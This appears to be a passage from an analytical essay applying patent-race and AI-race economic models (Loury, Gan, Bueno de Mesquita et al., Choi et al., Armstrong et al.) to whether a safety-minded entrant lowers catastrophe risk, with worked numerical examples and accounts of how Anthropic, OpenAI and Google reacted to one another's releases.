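In the following example, both versions assume that costs rise with the square of the finishing rate and that the discount rate is 10% a year. Costs are scaled so that, when there are two firms, each chooses a finishing rate of 0.10 in either version.

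| Firms | Rate per firm, costs up front | Average race | Rate per firm, costs until someone wins | Average race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 5.0 years | 0.100 | 5.0 years |
| 3 | 0.091 | 3.7 years | 0.107 | 3.1 years |
| 4 | 0.084 | 3.0 years | 0.111 | 2.3 years |

With more firms, the race gets shorter in both versions. In Loury's version, this requires a stability condition, meaning that when one firm raises its spending slightly, the others cut theirs by only a small amount. Extra firms then add more speed than the existing firms lose by spending less.

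The formula for total risk shows how much the disagreement matters. If every firm has a risk coefficient of 0.60 and the rate of safety progress is 0.10, two firms create a total risk of 40%. Four firms create a total risk of 46% if they pay up front and 49% if they pay as they go. It would be 48% if nobody reacted to the newcomers. A frontier developer has both kinds of cost, since it may build data centres years ahead but pays its researchers every month. In this example, misjudging the mix would change the risk estimate by a few percentage points, but the estimate would still be higher with four firms than with two.

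Other assumptions can remove the acceleration. In *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz model a market where sellers undercut each other's prices and a firm can run several projects aimed at the same innovation. The total number of projects and the effort put into each then do not depend on the number of firms, because a newcomer's projects replace ones the incumbents would have run. In that case, a careful entrant would not increase total speed, so its entry would improve safety as long as it was safer than the developers it displaced.

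Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveys the literature on competition and innovation and finds no prediction that holds under all market conditions. Competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when inventors have exclusive rights to their inventions and weakens it when they don't, though Gilbert notes important exceptions. AI race models in which one winner takes the whole prize resemble the case with exclusive rights. But if rivals can catch up within months, an extra competitor might reduce the reward for hurrying.

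Gilbert also explains that a monopolist gains less from inventing something better than a newcomer would, because the monopolist loses the profits from its old product. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962 about cheaper ways of producing an existing good, and Gilbert warns that it doesn't always apply to new products. If it applies to AI, a dominant company with a profitable existing business has some reason to take its time, and a founder who enters as its first rival to stop it from rushing may give it a reason to speed up.

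### Racing towards a prize with negative value

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster leaves a team with nothing, so the payoff from winning is never negative. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, allows the prize to have negative expected value. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

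The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm. Firms race even then. Dziuda explains that doom would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each firm values its own safe AGI at 100, a rival's at 0 and doom at −200, and the risk of doom is 28% with two firms, 32% with three and 36% with four. Reaching AGI first is worth 16 points with two firms, 4 with three and −8 with four, so the critical number lies between three and four. With four firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would still rather win than lose because a rival's victory is worth −72 to it.

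If one of the four firms quit, total risk would fall from 36% to 32%. But a rival would then be certain to win, which is worth −64 to the firm that quit, whereas racing with a one-in-four chance of winning is worth −56. The firm therefore stays in the race. A founder who says "it's coming anyway, so we are better off taking part" may be right that the company is better off, even if its participation leaves the world worse off.

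None of these firms has a special concern for safety. A company that warns of catastrophe while it races could be a careful developer, but an ordinary firm would have reason to do the same when the number of firms exceeds the critical number. Such a firm might also support regulation of the whole industry. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that calls for common rules need not reflect public-minded restraint, because such rules reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety.

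The effect of extra resources per firm on AGI safety also depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. With few firms, extra resources may improve safety because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. Above the critical number, they make AGI more dangerous and bring it about sooner. An investor who funds a safety-minded laboratory may therefore do good if two firms are competing but cause harm if there are six.

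In some of these models, more developers make the race more dangerous. But in an earlier one by Polborn (2025), two competitors are enough to create the danger, and additional competitors make the race less reckless.

### The hurdle for waiting one more month

Gan quantifies the pressure that each additional laboratory creates. In his model, each lab decides what share of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to spend on research into stronger AI models. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace of research, so a lab that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 22.

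At the end of the takeoff, each surviving lab has a business worth *B*, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any lab leaves every lab with nothing. Waiting makes the takeoff safer, but it delays the payoff and gives rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

Gan defines the "value of a month" as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. Let *V* be that reduction if all *N* labs wait together. A lab that waits alone reduces the hazard by only *V*/*N*, because in Gan's main version each lab accounts for one *N*th of the industry's danger.

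Against this benefit the lab sets two costs. Money that arrives a month later is worth less by the discount rate, *r*. The lab also falls behind in the contest, where each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ. When the labs are level, a month's delay costs a lab κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of what it expects to receive, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + *NB*). The lab accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least as large as these two costs together. Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle:

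V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, *r* at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.50, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. A lab accepts a month of delay only if the same delay by every lab would reduce cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Labs deciding together would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 points, because a common delay leaves each lab's odds of winning the prize unchanged and removes the full *V*.

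In Gan's calibration, the value of a month rises as labs put more into research, so a higher hurdle makes them stop at a higher research share. Adding a lab raises both terms. The first rises because each lab bears a smaller part of the danger, and the second rises because the effect of having one more rival to take the prize from outweighs the fall in π.

| Labs | Nr (% a month) | κ(N − 1)π (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period | Total risk |
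|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The middle row, for three labs, is an input. Gan takes the three companies, the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He assumes the prize share and the discount rate, then chooses κ so that three labs spend 50% of their compute on research. The rows for two and four labs are the model's predictions, and they depend on all of these assumptions.

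These results are especially sensitive to κ. If κ were half as large, three labs would spend 8% on research, and total risk would be 49%, which is lower than the risk with two labs in the table. If κ were twice as large, three labs would behave like the four in the bottom row. Nobody has measured how much a month's head start is worth in the AI race, and a factor-of-two error in that number could matter more than the arrival of a third company.

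In the bottom row, 95% goes to research, the highest share the model allows, and 5% goes to safety, leaving nothing for customers. Gan's labs can do this because their payoff doesn't include income from services. A real company that needs its customers' money would stop raising its research share sooner, so the step from three labs to four is less informative than the step from two to three. Adding a fifth lab changes nothing because the others cannot go any faster.

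The claim that each lab races harder also depends on how Gan counts the danger. In the table a fourth lab reduces every lab's part of the hazard from a third to a quarter. In his alternative version, with a fixed hazard per frontier, the discounting term stays at 0.75%, and the hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π.

With Gan's numbers, this is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, each lab races slightly less hard because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the industry stands to gain. Total risk still increases with each lab up to five, since there are more frontiers where something can go wrong. If four labs each kept spending 50% on research, total risk would be 84%. They would slow down a little, so the total would be somewhat below 84% but still above 75%.

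In both versions, therefore, adding another identical lab raises total risk, at least in the cases Gan calculates. The versions differ on whether it makes the other labs more reckless.

### A divided pool or new resources

In Gan's model, each lab has its own compute, so three labs have 50% more in total than two. In the fragmentation result of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms divide a fixed pool, so adding a third firm leaves each with less.

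Suppose an industry has 100 units of staff, chips and money, and that firms spend half of what they have on speed when there are two of them and 60% when there are three. The 60% is an assumption for this example and does not come from either paper. Each unit of speed adds 0.004 to the finishing rate, each unit of a firm's own safety work removes about 2% of the remaining danger of its system, and general safety knowledge grows at 0.10 a year, as before.

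| | Two firms | Three firms, same 100 units | Three firms, 150 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units spent on speed | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Safety units per firm | 25 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Risk coefficient | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Average race | 5.0 years | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |
| Total risk | 40% | 54% | 52% |

The third firm does about the same damage in both cases but in different ways. When it divides the existing pool, the race speeds up only a little, and the main harm is that each firm has much less left for safety. When it brings its own resources, each firm does more safety work than in the first case, but the race lasts little more than half as long as before.

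If the firms shared all their safety findings, so that every system benefited from the safety work of all three, total risk would be 31% with the divided pool and 23% with the new resources. Sharing helps more in the second case because the firms have 60 units of safety work to share instead of 40.

Real entrants both divide existing resources and add new ones. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so its first researchers came from an existing frontier developer. By Musk's account, Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015, which would mean that OpenAI also had to draw its first experts from a pool that Google dominated. But Musk's own backing of OpenAI did not come from Google, so at least some of the money was probably new to the race.

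It is harder to establish whether later investment in either company would otherwise have gone to a rival. An entrant's effect on the total resources available may also change over time. In a given year, factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so an entrant's purchases leave fewer for others. Over several years, its orders give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. An entrant can therefore take chips from rivals at first and increase the total supply later, in which case its effect on speed would be larger than its first years suggest.

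### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

Developers compete over when to release a system as well as when to finish it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that have each developed a system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now, or test it privately and decide later. To isolate the effect of competition, the paper compares the firms' behaviour with what would maximise their joint profit.

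Suppose two firms each have a system with a 30% chance of being unsafe, and private testing finds every fault. A firm that sells alone earns 100 in each of two periods if its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the firm pays 300 in liability when it releases the system and then withdraws it. If both firms sell from the start, they split these earnings and liabilities equally. But if one releases first and both systems turn out safe, the first firm keeps 80% of the market in the second period.

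Releasing alone now loses 20 points on average (70 in expected earnings minus 90 in expected liability), but the firm then gets 80 points instead of 50 in the second period if both systems are safe. If the two risks are independent, both systems are safe 49% of the time, so the head start is worth 14.7 points on average (49% of the extra 30). Because this is less than the 20 points lost, a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too.

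If the firm expects its rival to release now, it does better by releasing too. It gives up only 10 points, because the firms share the market, and prevents a loss of market share worth 14.7. Both firms waiting and both firms rushing are therefore equilibria. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If both firms had waited, each would be 10 points better off, and the public would avoid the harm from systems that testing would have stopped.

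Similar technology makes this worse. If the two systems share all their faults, both are safe 70% of the time, and the head start is worth 21 points. A firm then does better by releasing now even if its rival waits, and rushing is the only equilibrium. Choi and colleagues point out that most modern language systems build on a few similar models. An entrant whose founders learned their methods at an incumbent may well share its faults, and in this model that strengthens both firms' incentive to release early.

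Competition can also delay releases. When private tests are poor and the two firms' systems share faults, both firms learn from the first release. Each would prefer that the other take that risk, so fewer systems come out in the first period than would maximize their joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, competing firms rush when the danger is low and hold back too much when it is higher. When the danger is higher still, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

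This result is more hopeful than those of the other models because it suggests that firms might hold back just when the danger grows. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, that the system then causes no further harm, and that the firm survives to pay for the damage. If the first unsafe release caused an irreversible catastrophe, the other firm would have no chance to use what it had learned.

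## How rivals respond to a careful entrant

In the example of the careful entrant, whose risk coefficient was half its rivals', the incumbents did not change speed when it entered. Its entry lowered total risk by only 2.5 percentage points, so even a modest reaction from the incumbents could cancel the benefit or add to it.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists classify such reactions by the slope of the best response, which is how developer A's best speed changes as developer B speeds up. The two speeds are strategic complements if A's best speed rises, and strategic substitutes if it falls.

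The reaction curves in the patent-race models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde slope in opposite directions. The table uses the same costs as before, so two firms that react to each other settle at a finishing rate of 0.10 a year in both models.

| B's finishing rate | A's best reply if costs fall up front (Loury) | A's best reply if costs run until someone wins (Lee and Wilde) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
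| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.089 | 0.106 |

If B is faster, A's up-front spending is more likely to be wasted, but A pays yearly costs for less time. An extra rival would affect A in the same way.

The slope matters more once both firms react to each other. Suppose cheaper chips make A want to raise its rate by 0.010, whatever B does. If both slopes are 0.5, B adds half of A's increase, A adds half of B's, and so on in shrinking steps. A ends up 0.0133 faster and B 0.0067 faster, so the combined rate rises by 0.020, twice A's initial increase. If both slopes are −0.5, A still ends up 0.0133 faster, but B slows down by 0.0067, so the combined rate rises by only 0.0067.

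### Close races and hopeless ones

Whether speeds are complements depends partly on how close the race is. In Gan's contest, take a lab with a business worth *B* and a chance *p* of winning the prize, Π. One month of head start raises what it expects to receive by a fraction of about

κΠp(1 − p) / (B + Πp),

where κ measures how much an early arrival counts. With his baseline numbers (Π equal to 3*B* and κ equal to 0.075), the formula gives these values.

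| Lab's chance of the prize | Value of a month's head start (% of what the lab expects) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.25 |
| 33% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.25 |
| 80% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 0.3 |

A month's head start is worth most to a lab with a one-in-three chance of winning, and little to a lab that has almost no chance or has almost won.

When a rival speeds up, a lab's own chance of winning falls. This moves a lab that had an 80% chance towards the peak, where the incentive to hurry is strongest, and moves a lab that had a 20% chance further from it. The same newcomer can therefore make the favourite speed up and the weakest lab ease off.

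If all *N* labs are level, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning. Gan shows that their speeds are then complements if the ratio of the prize to each lab's business, Π/*B*, is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and substitutes if it is smaller. With two labs, any prize makes them complements. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times each lab's business, and with four, more than eight times. A large prize favours complements because a lab that has fallen behind has little value apart from its chance of winning, so each percentage point of that chance is a larger share of the value it has left.

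Economists found a similar pattern in models of races with several steps. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. A later laboratory test, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, gave their theory only limited support.

A follower may even give up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues study two firms that become more likely to make a discovery the longer they have worked on it. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research but not for both. The firm that started earlier will be the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile even if its rival never quits, and from then on the rival would expect to lose money by staying. The rival foresees this and drops out at once, even if it started only a little later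 and would have had almost as good a chance of winning.

This result holds only if the follower can never overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways to restore competition. If research has several stages, a follower may finish the first stage early and become the favourite. If firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, a follower may catch up before the leader can respond. Firms then compete hard while they are nearly level, and the others drop out if one gets far enough ahead.

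AI developers keep much of their research private, and a new method can change who is ahead, so overtaking looks possible. A careful entrant that starts far behind might therefore cause little reaction from rivals at first and a strong one when it catches up. Little reaction in the first few years would be weak evidence that the entrant does not speed up its rivals.

A founder might hope instead to get so far ahead that a careless rival quits. If one of the two equally fast incumbents in the worked example dropped out, the entrant would exactly make up for the lost speed, and total risk would fall from 40% to 30%. But firms in the patent models quit to avoid losing money. A company with a profitable search engine, or with investors who will fund losses for years, can keep racing from behind for much longer.

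### How much acceleration cancels the benefit

In the worked example, entry lowers total risk from 40% to 37.5%. The incumbents have a combined finishing rate of 0.20 and a coefficient of 0.60. The entrant has a finishing rate of 0.10 and a coefficient of 0.30, and σ is 0.10.

If the incumbents respond by speeding up by 25%, their combined rate rises to 0.25. Total risk becomes

(0.25 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.30) / (0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.45 = 40%,

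and the whole benefit of entry has gone. If they speed up by 10%, total risk is

(0.22 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.30) / (0.22 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.162 / 0.42 = 38.6%,

so a little over half of the benefit survives. If they slow down by 10% instead, total risk falls to 36.3%.

The same algebra gives a general limit. Let *R* be total risk before entry, v_e and a_e the entrant's rate and coefficient, ā the incumbents' average coefficient, and *u* the total rate that the incumbents add in response. If the incumbents speed up in equal proportion, entry lowers total risk only if

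u < v_e (R − a_e) / (ā − R).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.10 × 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.05, a quarter of the incumbents' original rate. The limit depends heavily on how safe the entrant is.

| Entrant's coefficient | Incumbents' speed-up that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 12.5% |
| 0.30 | 25% |
| 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 75% |
| 0 | 100% |

Even an entrant whose system could never cause a catastrophe would bring no benefit if it led its rivals to double their speed.

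These limits apply when the incumbents speed up without becoming more careless. If skipping some tests makes them 10% faster and raises their coefficient from 0.60 to 0.63, total risk is slightly above 40%. A small speed-up and a small loss of care can together cancel the benefit of entry, even when entry would still be worthwhile with either one alone.

The models differ on whether real developers would stay within the 25% limit. When a third firm joined two others in the earlier patent-race example, each incumbent slowed by 9% if firms paid their costs up front and sped up by 7% if they kept paying until someone won. With the entrant's rate kept at 0.10, total risk would be 36.4% and 38.3% respectively, so entry would help in both cases.

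In Gan's main version, a third lab shortens the takeoff period from 27.7 months to 18, making the pace about 54% faster. If incumbents in the worked example reacted that strongly, total risk would be 42.3%, and the careful entrant would have made things worse. Gan's calibration is not conclusive, but it shows that plausible-looking inputs can produce a reaction more than twice the size at which entry stops reducing risk.

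### When one lab holds back

A careful developer may also try to influence its rivals by going slowly. Gan tests this by fixing one lab's research share and letting the other two choose their best responses. All three labs start with a 50% share, and the total risk is 75%. The table compares one lab's restraint with a common rule that puts the same limit on all three.

| Restrained lab's research share | Other labs' research share | Total risk, one lab restrained | Total risk, common rule | Part of the common rule's reduction achieved |
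|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The 0.06% in the top row is the share that would maximise the labs' joint payoff if all three adopted it. A lab that adopts it alone almost stops capability research, and the other two cut their shares from 50% to 35%. Total risk falls by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction if all three adopted it.

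Most of this fall comes from the restrained lab's own frontier becoming almost harmless. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, total risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their slowing down accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points.

Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize worth three times each lab's business, which is exactly the boundary between complements and substitutes. The other labs therefore don't respond immediately when one lab holds back very slightly, but they do respond when it holds back a lot, because this moves them away from the point where a head start is most valuable. When one lab nearly stops, its chance of the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and the chance for each of the other two rises to nearly a half. A month's head start is then worth 2.25% to them instead of 2.5%, so they ease off a little.

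If the prize were smaller, slight restraint by one of three labs would make the other two speed up. By contrast, in the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, rivals slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, according to UChicago Harris.

These results are for an incumbent that slows down in a race that already has three labs, so they do not directly show whether a founder should enter. Entry adds a third lab to a race between two. Judging it therefore requires comparing the 57% risk with the risk from the other two labs alone, rather than with the 75% risk from three labs at full speed.

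The risk from two labs alone is 53% in Gan's main version and about 56% in his alternative version, where each frontier carries a fixed danger. Both are slightly below 57%, so a third lab that joined and then did almost no capability research would leave total risk about the same or a little higher.

Such an entrant would not have slowed anybody down either. In the alternative version, two labs on their own would also spend about 35% on research. Rivals hold back mostly because they face no serious third competitor, rather than because the entrant's restraint spreads to them, and the founder could have achieved the same result by staying out.

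Gan's model leaves out some reasons to have a slow lab. Every lab has the same technology, so the slow lab cannot invent a safety method that the others adopt. Each lab also chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, whereas a real lab could speed up if a competitor came close or slow down if it had a comfortable lead.

### Acceleration without direct rivalry

An entrant can also speed up developers that do not see it as a competitor, by making their work easier or cheaper.

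One way an entrant can speed up rivals is by showing that a method works. Suppose a lab does not know which of two methods will work and divides its compute equally between them. Once the entrant succeeds with one, the lab can put everything into that method, doubling its compute. On Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, the lab then works 41% faster at that stage, even if it has no interest in beating anyone.

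Careful developers also respond when a rival shows that a technique works. After seeing OpenAI's early success with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, Amodei moved Anthropic's researchers towards them in late 2024. This account comes from three unnamed people cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), which is based on Reuters reporting.

Publishing a method lets rivals use it, as well as showing them that it works. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress. But some safety methods also make models more useful. The same document mentions a debate over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was "really" safety research, since it also generates economic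 value. Anthropic thinks it was. A developer that publishes such a method may make rivals' systems safer and bring them to market sooner.

Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability results, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added to the shared frontier. Labs would then gain nothing by racing and would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Real publication falls short because it comes late, leaves out private work and reaches foreign rivals.

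Even in the ideal case, the model averages the labs' published research, so three labs that pool their work advance no faster than one lab working alone at the same research share. That leaves out the main worry about publishing, that pooled findings let everyone move faster. An entrant that publishes while its rivals keep their findings private would speed them up without removing their reason to race.

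An entrant can also attract investors to the whole field. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI received $10 billion from Microsoft in January 2023, less than two months after the success of its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT may not have caused the investment, since talks over such a sum may have begun earlier. But once investors think one developer can make money from AI, they have more reason to fund its competitors, including careless ones. Daily Sabah reports that by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed for stock-market listings, within about a week of each other.

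The effect of hiring is harder to predict. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports that dozens of top OpenAI researchers had left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Such moves slow the old employer and spread its knowledge to the new one. The field's total speed may change little if rival offers only move the same people around, but the field gains staff if higher pay brings in mathematicians and physicists who would have worked on something else.

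These indirect effects can outlast the entrant. If it shuts down, its rivals no longer need to beat it, but they keep the methods it published and the investors it persuaded. Leaving the race therefore undoes only part of the acceleration its entry caused.

### The record of rivals' reactions

In the best-documented case, Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Amodei later said in a podcast quoted by NDTV that the company had feared a release "would kick off an arms race".

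A rival may still hurry when an entrant is careful, as OpenAI did in 2022. Some OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. But rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and Altman told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible, according to people who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) concludes that without the rivalry, the boom in generative AI "might not have arrived so quickly".

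If these accounts are right, Anthropic's existence brought ChatGPT's release forward by up to four months, even though Anthropic had released nothing. This is fairly direct evidence that release dates are strategic complements, because the people involved describe the decision and its cause. But the evidence relies on unnamed sources, and March 2023 was a date officials had considered at one point, not a settled plan. OpenAI also had its own chat projects under way and might have launched early for another reason.

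If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, OpenAI would probably have responded even sooner than it did. Holding Claude back may therefore have delayed the boom by some months, and the evidence does not show that the decision was a mistake. Anthropic may still have hastened the boom compared with a world in which the company did not exist, and only that comparison bears on whether entry speeds up the race.

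Releasing a product earlier does not mean the whole race will end earlier. OpenAI built ChatGPT from models it already had, so rushing the release changed when the public could use them. The rush could have sped up the next models only indirectly, for example through extra revenue, investment and pressure on rivals.

In the worked example, the benefit of entry depends on whether the incumbents' reaction shortens the race or only changes the date of one product. With the careful entrant in the race and no reaction from the incumbents, the average race lasts three years and four months. To shorten it by four months, the incumbents would have to be about 17% faster. Total risk would then be 39.2%, and entry would reduce risk by 0.8 percentage points instead of 2.5. If the four months affected only the date of one product, the benefit would remain at 2.5 points.

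Google's response to ChatGPT is better documented. 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT* cites a New York Times report that the company declared an emergency and reassigned teams to build and release AI products before a conference expected in May 2023. On 1 February, Fortune (2023) described a memo telling one of Google's AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", and noted that Google had been more cautious than its rivals about who could use its systems. Five days later, Google announced a test launch of its own chatbot, Bard.

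Google clearly moved people and changed its priorities because of ChatGPT, but it is less clear how much sooner this led it to release its own chatbot. According to Goldman, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched one "maybe a few months down the line", and explained that the product still had many problems. If he was counting from ChatGPT's release, that is roughly when Bard appeared, so the reaction may have changed the date very little. However, Pichai has an interest in suggesting that Google was never far behind.

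OpenAI's founders had agreed to build AI more responsibly than Google, but by late 2022 their company was giving Google a reason to hurry. This fits the argument that a first serious rival can make a comfortable incumbent speed up. We can't infer from it how fast Google would have been moving by 2026 without OpenAI, because Microsoft or some other competitor might have provoked the same response a year or two later.

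OpenAI later came under pressure in turn. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a "code red" of his own. Goldman reports that he moved resources to ChatGPT, delayed other projects such as advertising, and promised a new reasoning model for the following week. Around the same time, a powerful update to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, led OpenAI to put more resources into its own coding product, Codex.

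Theory predicts reactions like these when firms are nearly level. But moving staff from advertising to a chatbot, or from consumer products to coding tools, redirects a company's effort and may leave its total research unchanged. The promised model was also nearly finished when Altman wrote his memo, so Gemini 3 could have affected its release date but hardly its training.

The same problem affects evidence from the timing of releases. The head of Arena, a company that ranks AI models, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. Two companies could release models close together because each speeds up to match the other. They could also do so because they buy new chips at about the same time, or because each keeps a finished model ready and waits for a good moment to release it. Only the first explanation implies that one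 company's presence speeds up the other's research.

Temporary pauses in training could be a cleaner test of how rivals respond, especially if a lab stops because of a fault in its own systems rather than something its rivals did. But a model that a rival releases during a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of a response, because the rival must have trained most or all of it beforehand. A response would show up in later decisions, such as starting a training run earlier or postponing an order for chips. Companies rarely publish such plans, so outsiders can see that a rival kept releasing models without knowing whether it sped up, slowed down or ignored the pause.

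## When a lead pays for extra safety work

Even if its rivals do not slow down, a developer with a long enough lead could reach the frontier first, stop there, and do safety work that a close race would not have allowed. This works only if the follower does not overtake it during the pause and the extra time makes the system noticeably safer.

### How much safety a lead allows

Armstrong and colleagues solve the race both when no team knows any team's capability and when every team knows all of them. Scores and payoffs are the same in both cases, so a team still values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*.

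Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and *s* its level of safety. To win, the follower has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Its system then works with a probability just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore undercuts the leader only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

Once its own safety would have to fall below (1 − *e*)*s*, the follower prefers to lose. The leader can therefore afford

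s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if this number is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 30% safety and the risk of disaster is 70%. With the same lead, it chooses 60% safety if enmity is 0.5, and total safety if enmity is 0.3 or below. If the teams are level, neither chooses any safety and disaster is certain.

### Whose caution counts

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. The extension below, which is not in their paper, lets enmity differ between teams.

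The *e* in the formula is the follower's enmity, which measures its temptation to undercut the leader on safety. In this model, a larger lead raises the leader's safety level, but the leader's own enmity has no effect. When the two scores are almost equal, the leader's system is safer than the follower's by Δ, so even a leader that does not mind who wins prefers to win. A hostile leader is already winning at Δ/*e* and has no reason to cut safety further, so both kinds of leader choose the same safety level.

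The leader can also maintain more safety when the follower fears catastrophe more. If the follower assigns disaster a payoff of −*D* instead of 0, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ(1 + *D*)/*e*. This is twice the level at *D* = 0 if the follower considers disaster as bad as its own success is good (*D* = 1).

With several followers, the leader has to deter each of them, so its safety level is the smallest ratio of lead to enmity, Δ/*e*. A rival 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2 would allow 50% safety, but a rival 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 would allow only 30%. A leader facing both is therefore limited to 30% by the more distant rival.

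Adding a careful newcomer behind the leader adds another ratio to this list. That can lower the smallest ratio or leave it unchanged, so it never raises the leader's safety. If the newcomer enters 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 30% to 20%. The newcomer would help only if it replaced the hostile rival. In that rival's position, 0.3 behind, a newcomer with an enmity of 0.5 would allow 50% safety, the limit set by the nearer rival.

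Taking the lead reduces total risk only if the margin is large enough. Suppose two incumbents have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and an enmity of 1, so total risk is 70%. A newcomer with a capability of 0.75 would lead by only 0.15, and total risk would rise to 85%. With a capability of 0.95, it would lead by 0.35, and total risk would fall to 65%. The results are the same whether the newcomer is careful or careless.

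Character matters again if the leader can commit to a safety level before the follower chooses. Suppose a leader that is 0.3 ahead commits to total safety. A single follower with an enmity of 1 then drops to just under 70% safety and wins, and total risk is 30% instead of 70%. The leader prefers this outcome if its own enmity is below about 0.57. But if the leader can reconsider, it can win the race back by cutting its own safety slightly, and the undercutting resumes. Two closely matched followers would also undercut each other, which would remove much of the benefit.

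### Why knowledge can hurt

When enmity and the range of capabilities (μ) are both 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), so the average risk is 67% with two teams and 75% with three. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the average risk is 50% with two teams and 67% with three.

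Two teams that don't know their capabilities both choose 50% safety in every race. Once they know them, the leader can choose more than 50% only if its lead is greater than 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. In about a fifth of races, the lead is below 0.1 and the risk is above 90%. Knowing their capabilities makes a few lopsided races safer but many close ones more dangerous, because a follower that knows it is just behind also knows it can win by reducing safety slightly.

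The size of this effect depends on enmity and on how widely capabilities vary. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these total risks for two teams.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, enmity 1 | μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | μ = 6, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 2.1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 8.1% |

In the right-hand column, if each team knows just its own capability, only weak teams gamble, and they rarely win. Teams that know both capabilities gamble whenever the race is close, whether they are strong or weak.
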